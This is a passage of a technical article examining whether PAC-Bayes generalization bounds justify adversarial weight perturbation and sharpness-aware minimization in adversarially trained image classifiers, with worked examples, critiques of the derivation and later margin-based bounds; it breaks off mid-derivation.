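# PAC-Bayes bounds as a justification for flattening the adversarial loss in weight space

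## The robust generalization gap and what a PAC-Bayes bound says

Adversarial training teaches neural networks, mostly image classifiers, to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person barely notices but the network misclassifies them. It works well on training images but much less well on new ones. One remedy, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), introduced in 2020, trains the network so that its loss under attack stays low even when its weights shift slightly. Its inventors justified it with a PAC-Bayes bound, a theorem from statistical learning theory that limits the error on new data in terms of the error on the training data. AWP improved robustness on standard benchmarks, but whether the theorem explains that improvement depends on what the bound covers and how large it is.

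Write $f_w$ for a network with weights $w$, $\ell$ for the loss on one example, and $n$ for the number of training examples. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_w \rho(w), \qquad \rho(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell(f_w(x_i'),y_i)$$

For each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the inner maximum selects the altered image $x_i'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x_i$ where the network's loss is highest. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered images. $\rho(w)$ is called the robust, or adversarial, loss. In practice, an attack called projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum. It changes the image in small steps that raise the loss, and after each step it moves the image back within distance $\epsilon$ if needed.

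When $\ell$ counts mistakes, the robust loss is the robust error, the share of images for which at least one allowed alteration produces a wrong label. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define it for new examples as the probability that the classifier errs anywhere in the allowed set around the input. Robust accuracy, or robustness, is one minus this error. The robust generalization gap is the robust error on new examples minus the robust error on the training examples. Both errors are measured using attacks, which can miss alterations that would have worked, so the measured values can underestimate the true robust error.

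The robust generalization gap is large on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network on it and reached 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points below the robust accuracy on training images. The same procedure gave around 90% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with only a small gap. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), the paper that introduced AWP, reports a 41-point gap for a PreAct ResNet-18 (a mid-sized residual network) after 200 passes through CIFAR-10, with 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images. According to the same paper, ordinary training on unaltered images always leaves a gap below 10 points.

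Some of the robust generalization gap may come from the data rather than the weights. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a toy problem with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions. One example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error. For robustness to a constant-sized change in every coordinate, the number of examples must grow roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, whatever learning algorithm chooses the weights.

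A network can have a small gap without being robust. An untrained network has almost no gap, since it fails equally on training images and new ones. A method that narrows the gap is useful only if it doesn't give up too much robustness on the training set.

### Flatness in weights and flatness in inputs

A loss is flat in weight space when moving the weights a short distance hardly raises it. For a shift $v$ the rise is

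$$\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)$$

and one can either average it over random shifts or take its maximum over all shifts up to some size. The two can differ a great deal, because in a space of millions of weights a random direction is seldom one of the steep ones. Both appear below under the name of flatness term: the average in PAC-Bayes bounds, the maximum in AWP.

Flatness in input space describes how the loss changes when the weights are fixed and each image is perturbed separately to maximize its own loss. Adversarial training already targets this kind of flatness, since it minimizes the loss on the perturbed images. A weight perturbation $v$, by contrast, is shared by all the images and changes the network's output on every one at once. A network can therefore have low loss around each training image even if a small change in its weights would raise the loss on many of them together.

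Measuring the robust loss at shifted weights requires running the attack again after every shift, because the worst altered image for $f_w$ is generally not the worst one for $f_{w+v}$. According to *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, two earlier studies reused the altered images from the unshifted network, so they underestimated the loss, and they found no connection between flatness and the gap.

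AWP minimizes the robust loss at the worst shifted weights:

$$\min_w\ \max_{v}\ \rho(w+v)\quad\text{with}\quad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|\ \text{for every layer } l$$

The radius is relative, so each layer can shift by at most $\gamma$ times the norm of its weights, with $\gamma$ typically around half a percent. A fixed radius would not suit layers whose weights differ in size. Its effect would also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, because in a network with ReLU activations (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged), multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output the same.

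### A PAC-Bayes theorem

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The theorem concerns a distribution over networks, and it needs two such distributions. The prior $P$ is a distribution over weights that one fixes before seeing the training data. The posterior $Q$ is one that may depend on the data in any way; despite the name, it need not come from Bayes' rule. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. With $q$ and $p$ for the two densities,

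$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and infinite when $Q$ puts weight where $P$ puts none.

Now let the loss lie between 0 and 1, as the robust error does. Let $\hat R(\theta)$ be the average loss of the network with weights $\theta$ on $n$ independently drawn training examples, and $R(\theta)$ its expected loss on a new one. In the form that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) use in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, the theorem is as follows. For any prior $P$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

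$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[R(\theta)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\hat R(\theta)]+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n}}$$

The confidence level is $1-\delta$, so with $\delta=0.05$ the inequality fails for at most one training set in twenty. The square root is the complexity term. It grows with the KL divergence between posterior and prior and shrinks as the sample grows. At a fixed KL divergence, four times as many examples roughly halve it.

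Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, shows where the KL divergence comes from by starting with a single network fixed in advance. For that network, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, implies that the true error exceeds the training error by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. This fails for a network chosen because it did well on the training set. If it was chosen from $M$ candidates, adding up the $M$ failure probabilities gives a valid bound with $\ln(M/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$. The extra $\ln M$ accounts for the choice and is exactly the KL divergence between a prior spread evenly over the $M$ candidates and a posterior concentrated on one of them. For a continuum of networks, the proof averages an exponential form of Hoeffding's inequality over the prior,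 then passes from prior to posterior by an identity due to Donsker and Varadhan, which introduces the KL divergence.

The posterior must be spread out, because a posterior concentrated on one exact setting of the weights has infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior, which makes the bound useless. The usual choice centres it on the trained weights, with $\theta=w+u$, where $u$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each weight. The theorem then bounds the average error of randomly perturbed copies of the network, not the error of $f_w$ itself, which is the network that anyone would deploy. The unperturbed network could still do worse on new images than its noisy copies do on average. Bounding the error of a single network requires an additional condition. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, require that,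 at least half of the time, the noise leaves the network's class scores nearly unchanged on every possible input.

If the prior is also Gaussian, centred at zero with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the KL divergence takes two lines. The normalizing constants of the densities cancel, and the log of their ratio at $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\|\theta\|^2-\|\theta-w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{2\,\theta\cdot w-\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

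The average of $\theta$ under the posterior is $w$, so the average of this expression is $(2\|w\|^2-\|w\|^2)/(2\sigma^2)$, or

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The number of weights does not appear explicitly. With unequal variances it would: Alquier's general formula has a further term proportional to the number of weights, which vanishes only when the variances match. Putting the result into the theorem, and adding and subtracting $\hat R(w)$, gives

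$$\mathbb{E}_u[R(w+u)]\le \hat R(w)+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_u[\hat R(w+u)]-\hat R(w)}_{\text{flatness term}}+\underbrace{4\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n}}}_{\text{complexity term}}$$

This is the form from which the AWP paper starts.

### A two-weight example

Suppose training has set a model's two weights to $w=(3,4)$, so $\|w\|^2=25$. There are 10,000 training examples and $\delta=0.05$. The robust training loss is zero at $w$, and shifting the weights by $u$ raises it to $\|u\|^2/10$, capped at 1. These invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff between the terms.

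| Noise σ | KL divergence | Complexity term | Average perturbed training loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,250 | 1.42 | 0.002 | 1.42 |
| 0.3 | 139 | 0.49 | 0.018 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 25.5 | 0.25 | 0.098 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 12.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2.0 | 3.1 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

With very little noise, the perturbed copies fit the training data almost perfectly, but the bound is above 1, which makes it vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. More noise lowers the complexity term and raises the perturbed training loss, and the best balance in the table is near $\sigma=0.7$. We can't just pick the best row afterwards, because the prior depends on $\sigma$ and we must choose it before seeing the data. As with $M$ candidates, replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/5$ makes the bound cover all five rows. This raises the bound at $\sigma=0.7$ only slightly, from 0.346 to 0.351.

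Flatness makes the bound smaller. If the loss rose half as fast, as $\|u\|^2/20$, the bound at $\sigma=0.7$ would fall from 0.35 to 0.30.

But scaling up a model's weights can make it look flatter at a fixed noise level without changing its predictions. Suppose the model is a linear classifier, whose predictions stay the same if both weights grow tenfold. At $(30,40)$ the loss rises only as $\|u\|^2/1000$, so with $\sigma=1$ the average perturbed loss drops from 0.20 to 0.002, which makes the model a hundred times flatter by that measure. The KL divergence also rises a hundredfold, and the bound returns to 1.42. For this reason, Neyshabur and colleagues rejected sharpness (the opposite of flatness) as a measure on its own and paired it with the norm of the weights.

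### Three uses of a bound

A PAC-Bayes bound can certify an error rate if it is well below 1, but a held-out test set is a strong alternative. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 fresh test images give the error of one fixed network under one fixed attack to within about 1.4 percentage points, at 95% confidence and without a prior. The advantage of a PAC-Bayes bound is that no data need be set aside. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) study what makes such a bound tight. Their smallest example has 500 training examples and two classifiers with equal prior weight, one that makes no training errors and one that errs half the time. The bound is 0.062, and it is this low because the prior already puts half its weight on the classifier with no training errors. They prove that, for most bounds in the literature, the best obtainable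 guarantee depends only on how the prior distributes its weight over low and high training errors. A Gaussian prior centred at zero, over the millions of weights of an image network, gives almost no probability to networks that classify well, let alone robustly. Many of the tight bounds for deep networks therefore use a prior trained on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantees are usually close to those obtained by training on that part alone and using the rest as a test set.

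A bound too loose to certify anything may still rank models correctly. For example, bounds of 50 for one network and 80 for another certify nothing, but their order might be right. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such rankings in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, using networks with ordinary, not adversarial, training. They looked at pairs of models in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that model had the larger generalization gap. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalization (a layer that rescales activations), with the weight norm as the complexity measure, the ranking was wrong in 49.5% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance, when they measured sharpness as curvature at the exact weights. When they measured it using noise of half of each weight's size, the ranking was wrong in 3.4% of pairs.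 For a wide residual network without normalization, no combination they tried worked well. Ranking can therefore succeed, but it depends on the size of the perturbation and on the architecture.

The remaining use is to predict which changes to training will help, and a measure that ranks models well may still fail at this. Cheng and colleagues give the example of weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training. It often improves test performance, but the weight norm is an unreliable guide across models because rescaling the layers changes it without changing the network's function. They generally expect a measure that ranks models well to make a promising training penalty, though not in every case, and they see no reason why a good penalty should rank models well. A change to training can also lower an upper bound on the error without lowering the error itself. A held-out test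 set certifies a model's error very well but doesn't show what to change in training.

AWP is a change to training, so if a bound justifies it, deliberately lowering the bound's flatness term should shrink the robust generalization gap. Other changes that lower the bound should shrink the gap too. It isn't enough for the bound to hold and to correlate with the gap across trained networks.

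## The PAC-Bayes argument for adversarial weight perturbation

The theoretical argument for AWP seems to have come after the method. A reviewer of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* listed the lack of theoretical justification as a weakness, and the final paper gives one in a short analysis. The analysis starts from the PAC-Bayes bound that Neyshabur and colleagues used for ordinary training and ends at the quantity that AWP minimizes.

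### The derivation

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* sets $\ell$ to the 0-1 loss (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise), so $\rho(w)$ is the robust error on the training set. It uses the three-part bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise of the same variance $\sigma^2$. The noisy copies' average robust error on new examples, $\mathbb{E}_u[R(w+u)]$, is at most the sum of $\rho(w)$, the flatness term and the complexity term.

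The next step ties the noise to the size of the weights by setting $\sigma=\alpha\|w\|$ for some fixed $\alpha$. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the norm cancels:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\alpha^2\|w\|^2}=\frac{1}{2\alpha^2}$$

The complexity term now depends only on $\alpha$, $n$ and $\delta$, and the paper treats it as a constant. It concludes that the flatness term bounds the robust generalization gap, although strictly it is the flatness term plus the constant that does so. Finally, an average cannot exceed a maximum,

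$$\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]\le\max_u\rho(w+u)$$

and AWP minimizes the maximum. AWP therefore controls the bound, which, according to the paper, "theoretically justifies why AWP works".

The paper misprints two of these formulas. In the bound, the logarithm is not divided by $n$, so the complexity term is printed as $4\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/n+\ln(2n/\delta)}$, which is above 3 for every sample size and grows as data are added. The paper's next formula correctly divides the logarithm by $n$, but gives the constant as $1/(2\alpha)$ where the Gaussian formula gives $1/(2\alpha^2)$.

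In the two-weight example from the previous section, $\|w\|=5$ and the best noise level was $\sigma=0.7$, so $\alpha=0.14$. The correct constant is then 25.5, which gives a complexity term of 0.25. The printed constant of 3.6 would lower the term to 0.16, while the misplaced logarithm would raise it to 14. The wrong constant is more harmful because it makes the guarantee look better than it is, and its error grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. At $\alpha=0.001$, the printed constant is 500 and the correct one is 500,000. Neither error affects the logic of the derivation, which only requires that the term not vary with the weights.

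The factor of 4 in the complexity term comes from a simplification. Neyshabur and colleagues start from a tighter inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_u[R(w+u)]\le \mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]\,K}+K,\qquad K=\frac{2\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2n/\delta)\right)}{n-1}$$

and loosen it to separate flatness from complexity. In the two-weight example the tighter form gives 0.13 instead of 0.35. It is also a little kinder to AWP's argument, since the perturbed training loss appears in two terms and a flatter network gains in both.

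### Why the theorem covers the robust loss

The PAC-Bayes theorem needs a loss that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of one set of weights and one example. The worst-case 0-1 loss does this:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta;x,y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f_\theta(x')\ne y\right]$$

The adversarial 0-1 loss equals 1 if any allowed alteration $x'$ of $x$ makes the network with weights $\theta$ err, and 0 otherwise. For weights fixed in advance, its values on independent training examples are independent numbers between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The rest of the proof concerns only the distributions over weights and does not involve the maximum over $x'$, so the PAC-Bayes theorem holds unchanged.

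The theorem requires a new attack for each draw of the weights. If the altered images were computed once, at $w$, and reused for every noisy copy, they would depend on $w$, and through $w$ on the whole training set, so the losses would no longer be independent. The theorem also concerns the true maximum, which projected gradient descent only approximates. It can be applied to a loss defined as failure under a particular attack, but then it bounds only the error under that attack.

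The argument isn't specific to adversarial training. The attack radius $\epsilon$ doesn't appear in the complexity term, and the same argument justifies perturbing the weights in ordinary training, where $\epsilon=0$, or with a loss that counts errors on blurred images. At equal $\alpha$ and equal sample size, the bound can therefore explain why the gap is so much larger in adversarial training than in ordinary training only through the flatness term.

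Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) proposed the version with $\epsilon=0$ in the same year, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Their method, now known as SAM, trains ordinary networks on the loss at the worst nearby weights. They also motivated it with a PAC-Bayes bound and gave a full proof, so their paper is the natural place to look for repairs to the AWP derivation.

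### Gaps in the derivation

Only the posterior may depend on the trained weights, but the derivation gives the prior and the posterior the same weight-dependent noise level, $\sigma=\alpha\|w\|$. The source has the same gap. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest noise that grows with the magnitude of each weight, $\sigma_i=\alpha|w_i|+\beta$, and write the KL divergence as $\sum_i w_i^2/(2\sigma_i^2)$, which also requires a prior that depends on the trained weights. A union bound over a list of candidate priors can fix this, much as it handled the five noise levels in the two-weight example.

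Apart from the problem with the prior, scaling the noise with the weights is sensible. The norm still matters, because a network with larger weights now has to tolerate larger noise. The linear models with weights $(3,4)$ and $(30,40)$ make the same predictions, and they now have equal flatness terms and equal complexity terms, as they should.

A single noise level for the whole network works less well under rescaling between layers, because the same noise disturbs a shrunken layer far more. The AWP algorithm avoids this problem by giving each layer its own radius. The derivation uses one $\sigma$ throughout, so its perturbation differs somewhat from the algorithm's. Giving each layer noise proportional to its own norm would remove this difference, but would require a list of candidate priors for every layer.

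The step from average to maximum has a more serious problem. Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so the average loss is guaranteed not to exceed the maximum only if the maximum is taken over all possible weights. Some of those weights give a network that gets everything wrong, so that maximum is useless. AWP takes its maximum over a small neighbourhood, and the average can exceed it. In the two-weight example with $\sigma=0.7$, the maximum over a ball of radius 0.7 is $0.7^2/10=0.049$, half the average perturbed loss of 0.098.

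With millions of weights, nearly all the noise falls outside a ball whose radius equals $\sigma$. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $k$ weights has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{k}$. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so $\sqrt{k}$ is about 3,300. For typical noise to fit inside a ball of radius $\gamma\|w\|$, we need $\alpha$ to be about $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$, and the KL divergence becomes

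$$\frac{1}{2\alpha^2}=\frac{k}{2\gamma^2}$$

This is still constant during training, but it again depends on the number of weights, $k$. At the typical $\gamma=0.005$ it equals $20{,}000\,k$, which puts the complexity term above 8,000 for a ResNet-18 on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Calling the term a constant hides how large it must be for the noise to match AWP's perturbation.

AWP also replaces the bound's 0-1 loss with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$ is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, because a network that errs gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. Low cross-entropy at the shifted weights therefore implies low robust training error there. This substitution loosens the bound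 further, however, and cross-entropy can fall merely because a network becomes more confident in answers that were already right.

The paper also describes AWP as exactly optimizing the worst case, but the default algorithm takes a single gradient step in weight space, computed on one batch of images. That step finds a bad perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so its loss can be lower than the maximum the derivation needs.

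### The repair by Foret and colleagues

The theorem of Foret and colleagues closes the gaps in the prior and in the maximum. In the notation used here, with $\hat R$ for the training loss, $R$ for the expected loss on a new example and $r$ for the radius of the perturbation, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(w)\le\max_{\|v\|\le r}\hat R(w+v)+\sqrt{\frac{k\ln\left(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{r^2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{k}}\right)^2\right)+4\ln\frac{n}{\delta}+8\ln(6n+3k)}{n-1}}$$

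It holds on one added condition, $R(w)\le\mathbb{E}_u[R(w+u)]$, meaning that Gaussian noise in the weights doesn't lower the expected loss.

The proof lets the prior have its own variance $\sigma_P^2$, separate from the noise variance $\sigma^2$ of the posterior. The KL divergence is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac12\left[\frac{k\sigma^2+\|w\|^2}{\sigma_P^2}-k+k\ln\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

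and it is smallest at $\sigma_P^2=\sigma^2+\|w\|^2/k$. That value depends on the trained weights, so nobody may choose it directly. Foret and colleagues instead fix an infinite grid of candidates in advance, $\sigma_P^2=c\,e^{(1-j)/k}$ for $j=1,2,3,\dots$, and let the bound for candidate $j$ fail with probability $6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. Neighbouring candidates differ by a factor of only $e^{1/k}$, which means that one of them lies close enough to the ideal value to cost at most an extra 1/2:

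$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\frac12\left[1+k\ln\left(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{k\sigma^2}\right)\right]$$

The union bound over the infinite grid adds at most $2\ln(6n+3k)$ to the numerator before the final rounding. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this is about 35, which is tiny compared with a KL divergence in the millions.

Choosing the prior's variance from a grid reduces the KL divergence by more than the penalty it adds to the bound. With noise that fits AWP's ball at $\gamma=0.005$, the matched prior gave a KL divergence of $20{,}000\,k$. The grid gives about $\frac12k\ln(1+1/\gamma^2)$, or $5.3\,k$, which is nearly 4,000 times smaller. The AWP derivation uses the matched prior to simplify the complexity term, but that prior would be a poor choice even if it were valid.

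The proof then turns the average over noise into a maximum over a ball. The squared length of the noise, divided by $\sigma^2$, follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, and a standard tail inequality gives

$$\|u\|\le\sigma\left(\sqrt{k}+\sqrt{\ln n}\right)\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

Foret and colleagues set $r$ equal to the right-hand side. When the noise stays inside the ball, the loss is at most the maximum over the ball, and when the noise falls outside, the loss is at most 1. So the average loss is at most $(1-1/\sqrt n)$ times the maximum, plus $1/\sqrt n$. With 50,000 training images, the extra term is 0.0045. This step requires a loss of at most 1, a condition Foret and colleagues don't list. Cross-entropy can exceed 1, so their theorem doesn't cover it any better than the AWP derivation does.

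In the two-weight example, with 10,000 training examples, the noise may fall outside the ball once in a hundred draws. At $\sigma=0.7$, this requires a radius of 2.12. The maximum loss inside the ball is 0.45, compared with an average of 0.098. The inequality is now valid, but the bound rises from 0.35 to 0.70.

The added condition extends the guarantee from the noisy copies to the deployed network $f_w$. Foret and colleagues expect it to hold for the final weights in practice, though not for all weights. For small noise, the condition amounts to the expected loss curving upwards on average around $w$, because the noise is as likely to go up a slope as down it, so the effect of any slope averages out. This is plausible for a network that training has brought near a minimum. But adversarial training can run long past the point where test robustness peaks, leaving the final weights near a minimum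 of the training loss but not of the expected robust loss. Because the condition concerns the expected loss, testing it would take held-out data.

The robust error is a bounded loss, so the theorem applies to it unchanged. However, the theorem requires $r$ to be fixed before training, and the top of its grid of priors depends on $r$, whereas AWP's radius is a fraction of the norm of the trained weights. A grid on an absolute scale, or a second union bound over values of $r$, would fix this but add another logarithmic term to the bound. AWP also sets a separate radius for each layer, so each layer needs the same fix.

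The repaired bound is still vacuous in practice. The proof starts with the case $\|w\|^2>r^2(e^{4n/k}-1)$, in which the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the theorem holds trivially. With $n=50{,}000$ images and $k=11$ million weights, avoiding this case requires a perturbation more than seven times as long as the weight vector. AWP's perturbation is about half a percent as long as the weight vector.

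### Worst-case and random perturbation

Whatever the prior, the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the error in terms of the average loss over random noise. The derivation then replaces this average with the maximum loss, which gives a looser bound. The obvious way to get a low bound is to train with random noise, which minimizes the average directly and needs no search for a bad direction. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer AWP to random perturbation, yet the AWP paper reports that random perturbation hardly improved test robustness.

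How much the maximum overstates the average depends on how unevenly the loss curves. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ be the curvatures of the loss along perpendicular directions in weight space near a minimum. Noise of typical length $r$ raises the loss on average by $\frac{r^2}{2}$ times the mean of the $\lambda_i$, while the worst shift of length $r$ raises it by $\frac{r^2}{2}$ times the largest. If 100 directions out of a million have equal positive curvature and the rest are flat, the maximum increase is 10,000 times the average. Flattening those 100 directions would greatly reduce the maximum, but the theorem contains the average, which might have been negligible from the start.

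Neyshabur and colleagues first tested worst-case sharpness on a VGG network (an older convolutional design) trained on parts of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. A network fitted to random labels can't generalize, so it should score worse on a good measure. Among smaller networks, however, the random-label ones were flatter by the worst-case measure. They then turned to average sharpness paired with the norm of the weights, which distinguished the two kinds correctly. They did not tune the balance between sharpness and norm by minimizing the bound numerically, because the bound doesn't combine the two tightly. The AWP derivation takes their average-case bound, fixes the norm part as a constant and replaces average sharpness with a worst-case measure.

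The most direct criticism of this step comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, who treat SAM and AWP as nearly the same algorithm and name both papers' bounds as inconclusive. Replacing the average by the maximum, they write, "only makes the bound less tight". Their further objection is about batches. The theorem involves a single worst shift for the entire training set. In practice SAM computes a separate shift for each small batch, and AWP does the same. Since the sum of separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum, the three training objectives line up for any fixed weights, leaving aside the small tail term:

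$$\text{average over noise}\ \le\ \text{one worst shift for all the data}\ \le\ \text{a worst shift for each batch}$$

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with each of these objectives and with none of them. Only the version with a separate shift for each batch of 128 images substantially improved test error. Random noise gave a marginal improvement, and one shift for the whole training set did little. The only method that worked well was therefore the one with the loosest bound. They acknowledge that nobody has tight bounds for large networks even without weight perturbation, but argue that the methods with tighter bounds should at least have performed better than those with looser ones.

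Foret and colleagues had already found that smaller batches tended to give better generalization, and that sharpness measured on small batches tracked the generalization gap better than sharpness measured on the whole training set, which is the measure their theorem suggests. They left the matter for future work.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two possible explanations for the benefit of small batches that would leave the bound intact. The first was that a single gradient step finds the worst shift more accurately on fewer images. It does, but taking ten steps instead of one did not noticeably improve test error. The second was that small batches interact with batch normalization, but the benefit persisted in networks with group normalization, which doesn't depend on the batch. They propose instead that the per-batch objective leads gradient descent to different solutions, and they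 prove a version of this for diagonal linear networks, a simplified model whose coefficients are products of trained parameters.

Searching harder for the worst shift has made little difference to test performance in experiments, though it should help if the maximum in the bound is what matters. Foret and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with one to five gradient steps in the search. Going from one step to five raised the estimated sharpness from 0.17 to 2.26, so a single step had missed most of it, but the test error was 2.77% in both cases. On CIFAR-100 the extra steps helped slightly. The AWP paper found almost the same test robustness with one, five or ten steps.

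One reply to the ranking argument is that it orders the three objectives at fixed weights, while the three methods end at different weights. A network trained with a separate shift for each batch could have the lowest average loss under random noise, and it would then rank first under the original PAC-Bayes bound, which keeps the average. The AWP paper has some evidence of this kind. It plots the loss along random directions and finds that AWP flattens it at far smaller perturbations than random noise does. The worst-case search may then be an efficient way to reduce the average, a claim about optimization that only experiments can support. This reading fits the paper's remark that it uses the maximum for efficient and effective optimization.

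Andriushchenko and Flammarion also give a counterexample to the claim that flatness itself explains lower test error. Networks trained with SAM on batches of 1,024 were flatter than networks trained without it on batches of 128, by the worst-case measure on sets of 128 images, but had higher test error: 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10, and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. When networks trained with and without SAM used the same batch size, the flatter ones had lower test error. All these experiments use ordinary training. They count against the argument for AWP because it has the same form as the argument for SAM, but they don't establish that batch size matters equally for AWP.

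More recent theory for SAM keeps the same structure. The bound in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) replaces the maximum with the largest curvature of the training loss, multiplied by the number of weights. It keeps the union bound over priors and the condition that noise doesn't lower the expected loss, and it assumes that the loss and its third derivative are bounded. It still uses the loss over the entire training set, so the objection about batches still applies. Using the largest curvature also again replaces the average with the steepest direction.

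Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), who also work on adversarial training, reached a similar conclusion in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*. They write that AWP replaces the right-hand side of the bound with a worst-case loss plus a constant, which is "only loosely connected to the bound". Their description of the derivation is accurate, although they were proposing a competing method and their statement of the theorem repeats the misplaced logarithm. They say the square root makes the bound hard to minimize over posteriors, so they start from a linear form of the PAC-Bayes bound that they can minimize directly.

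## Later robust bounds based on margins and weight norms

The bound behind AWP applies to randomly perturbed copies of a network. To extend it to the trained network, Foret and colleagues had to assume that noise doesn't lower the expected loss. Other PAC-Bayes bounds avoid that assumption by using the margin by which the correct class outscores the others. These bounds contain norms of the weight matrices instead of a flatness term, so they support AWP only indirectly.

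### From noisy copies to one trained network

A classifier gives every class a score and predicts the highest-scoring class. Its margin on an example is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. For a threshold $\mu$, the margin error is the share of examples with a margin of $\mu$ or less. At $\mu=0$ this is the usual error, while a positive threshold also counts correct predictions with small margins. $R_\mu(w)$ denotes the margin error on new examples, and $\hat R_\mu(w)$ denotes it on the training set.

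Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro devised the argument for ordinary training in 2017, and Xiao and colleagues restate it before extending it. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes each class score by less than $\mu/4$ on every possible input. Keep only the noisy copies for which this holds. In such a copy $\theta$, the difference between any two scores is within $\mu/2$ of its value in the trained network. So wherever $f_w$ errs on a new example, the copy's margin is below $\mu/2$. Likewise, wherever the copy's margin on a training example is at most $\mu/2$, the margin of $f_w$ is at most $\mu$. In symbols,

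$$R_0(w)\le R_{\mu/2}(\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat R_{\mu/2}(\theta)\le\hat R_\mu(w)$$

The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average of $R_{\mu/2}(\theta)$ by the average of $\hat R_{\mu/2}(\theta)$ plus a complexity term, so it links the two inequalities:

$$R_0(w)\le\hat R_\mu(w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}$$

Discarding the copies that moved too far raises the KL divergence to at most $2(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+1)$, because the remaining copies together have probability at least one half. The constants in the formula already account for this increase.

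Both averages over noise have disappeared, and the flatness term with them. In exchange, the training error now includes correct predictions with small margins, and the noise must be small enough to satisfy the condition on every possible input. How much noise that allows depends on the weight matrices. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases, and add noise $U_l$ to each layer's matrix $W_l$. If no $\|U_l\|_2$ exceeds $\|W_l\|_2/L$, the vector of class scores moves by at most

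$$e\,\|x\|\,\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_2\ \sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\|U_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_2}$$

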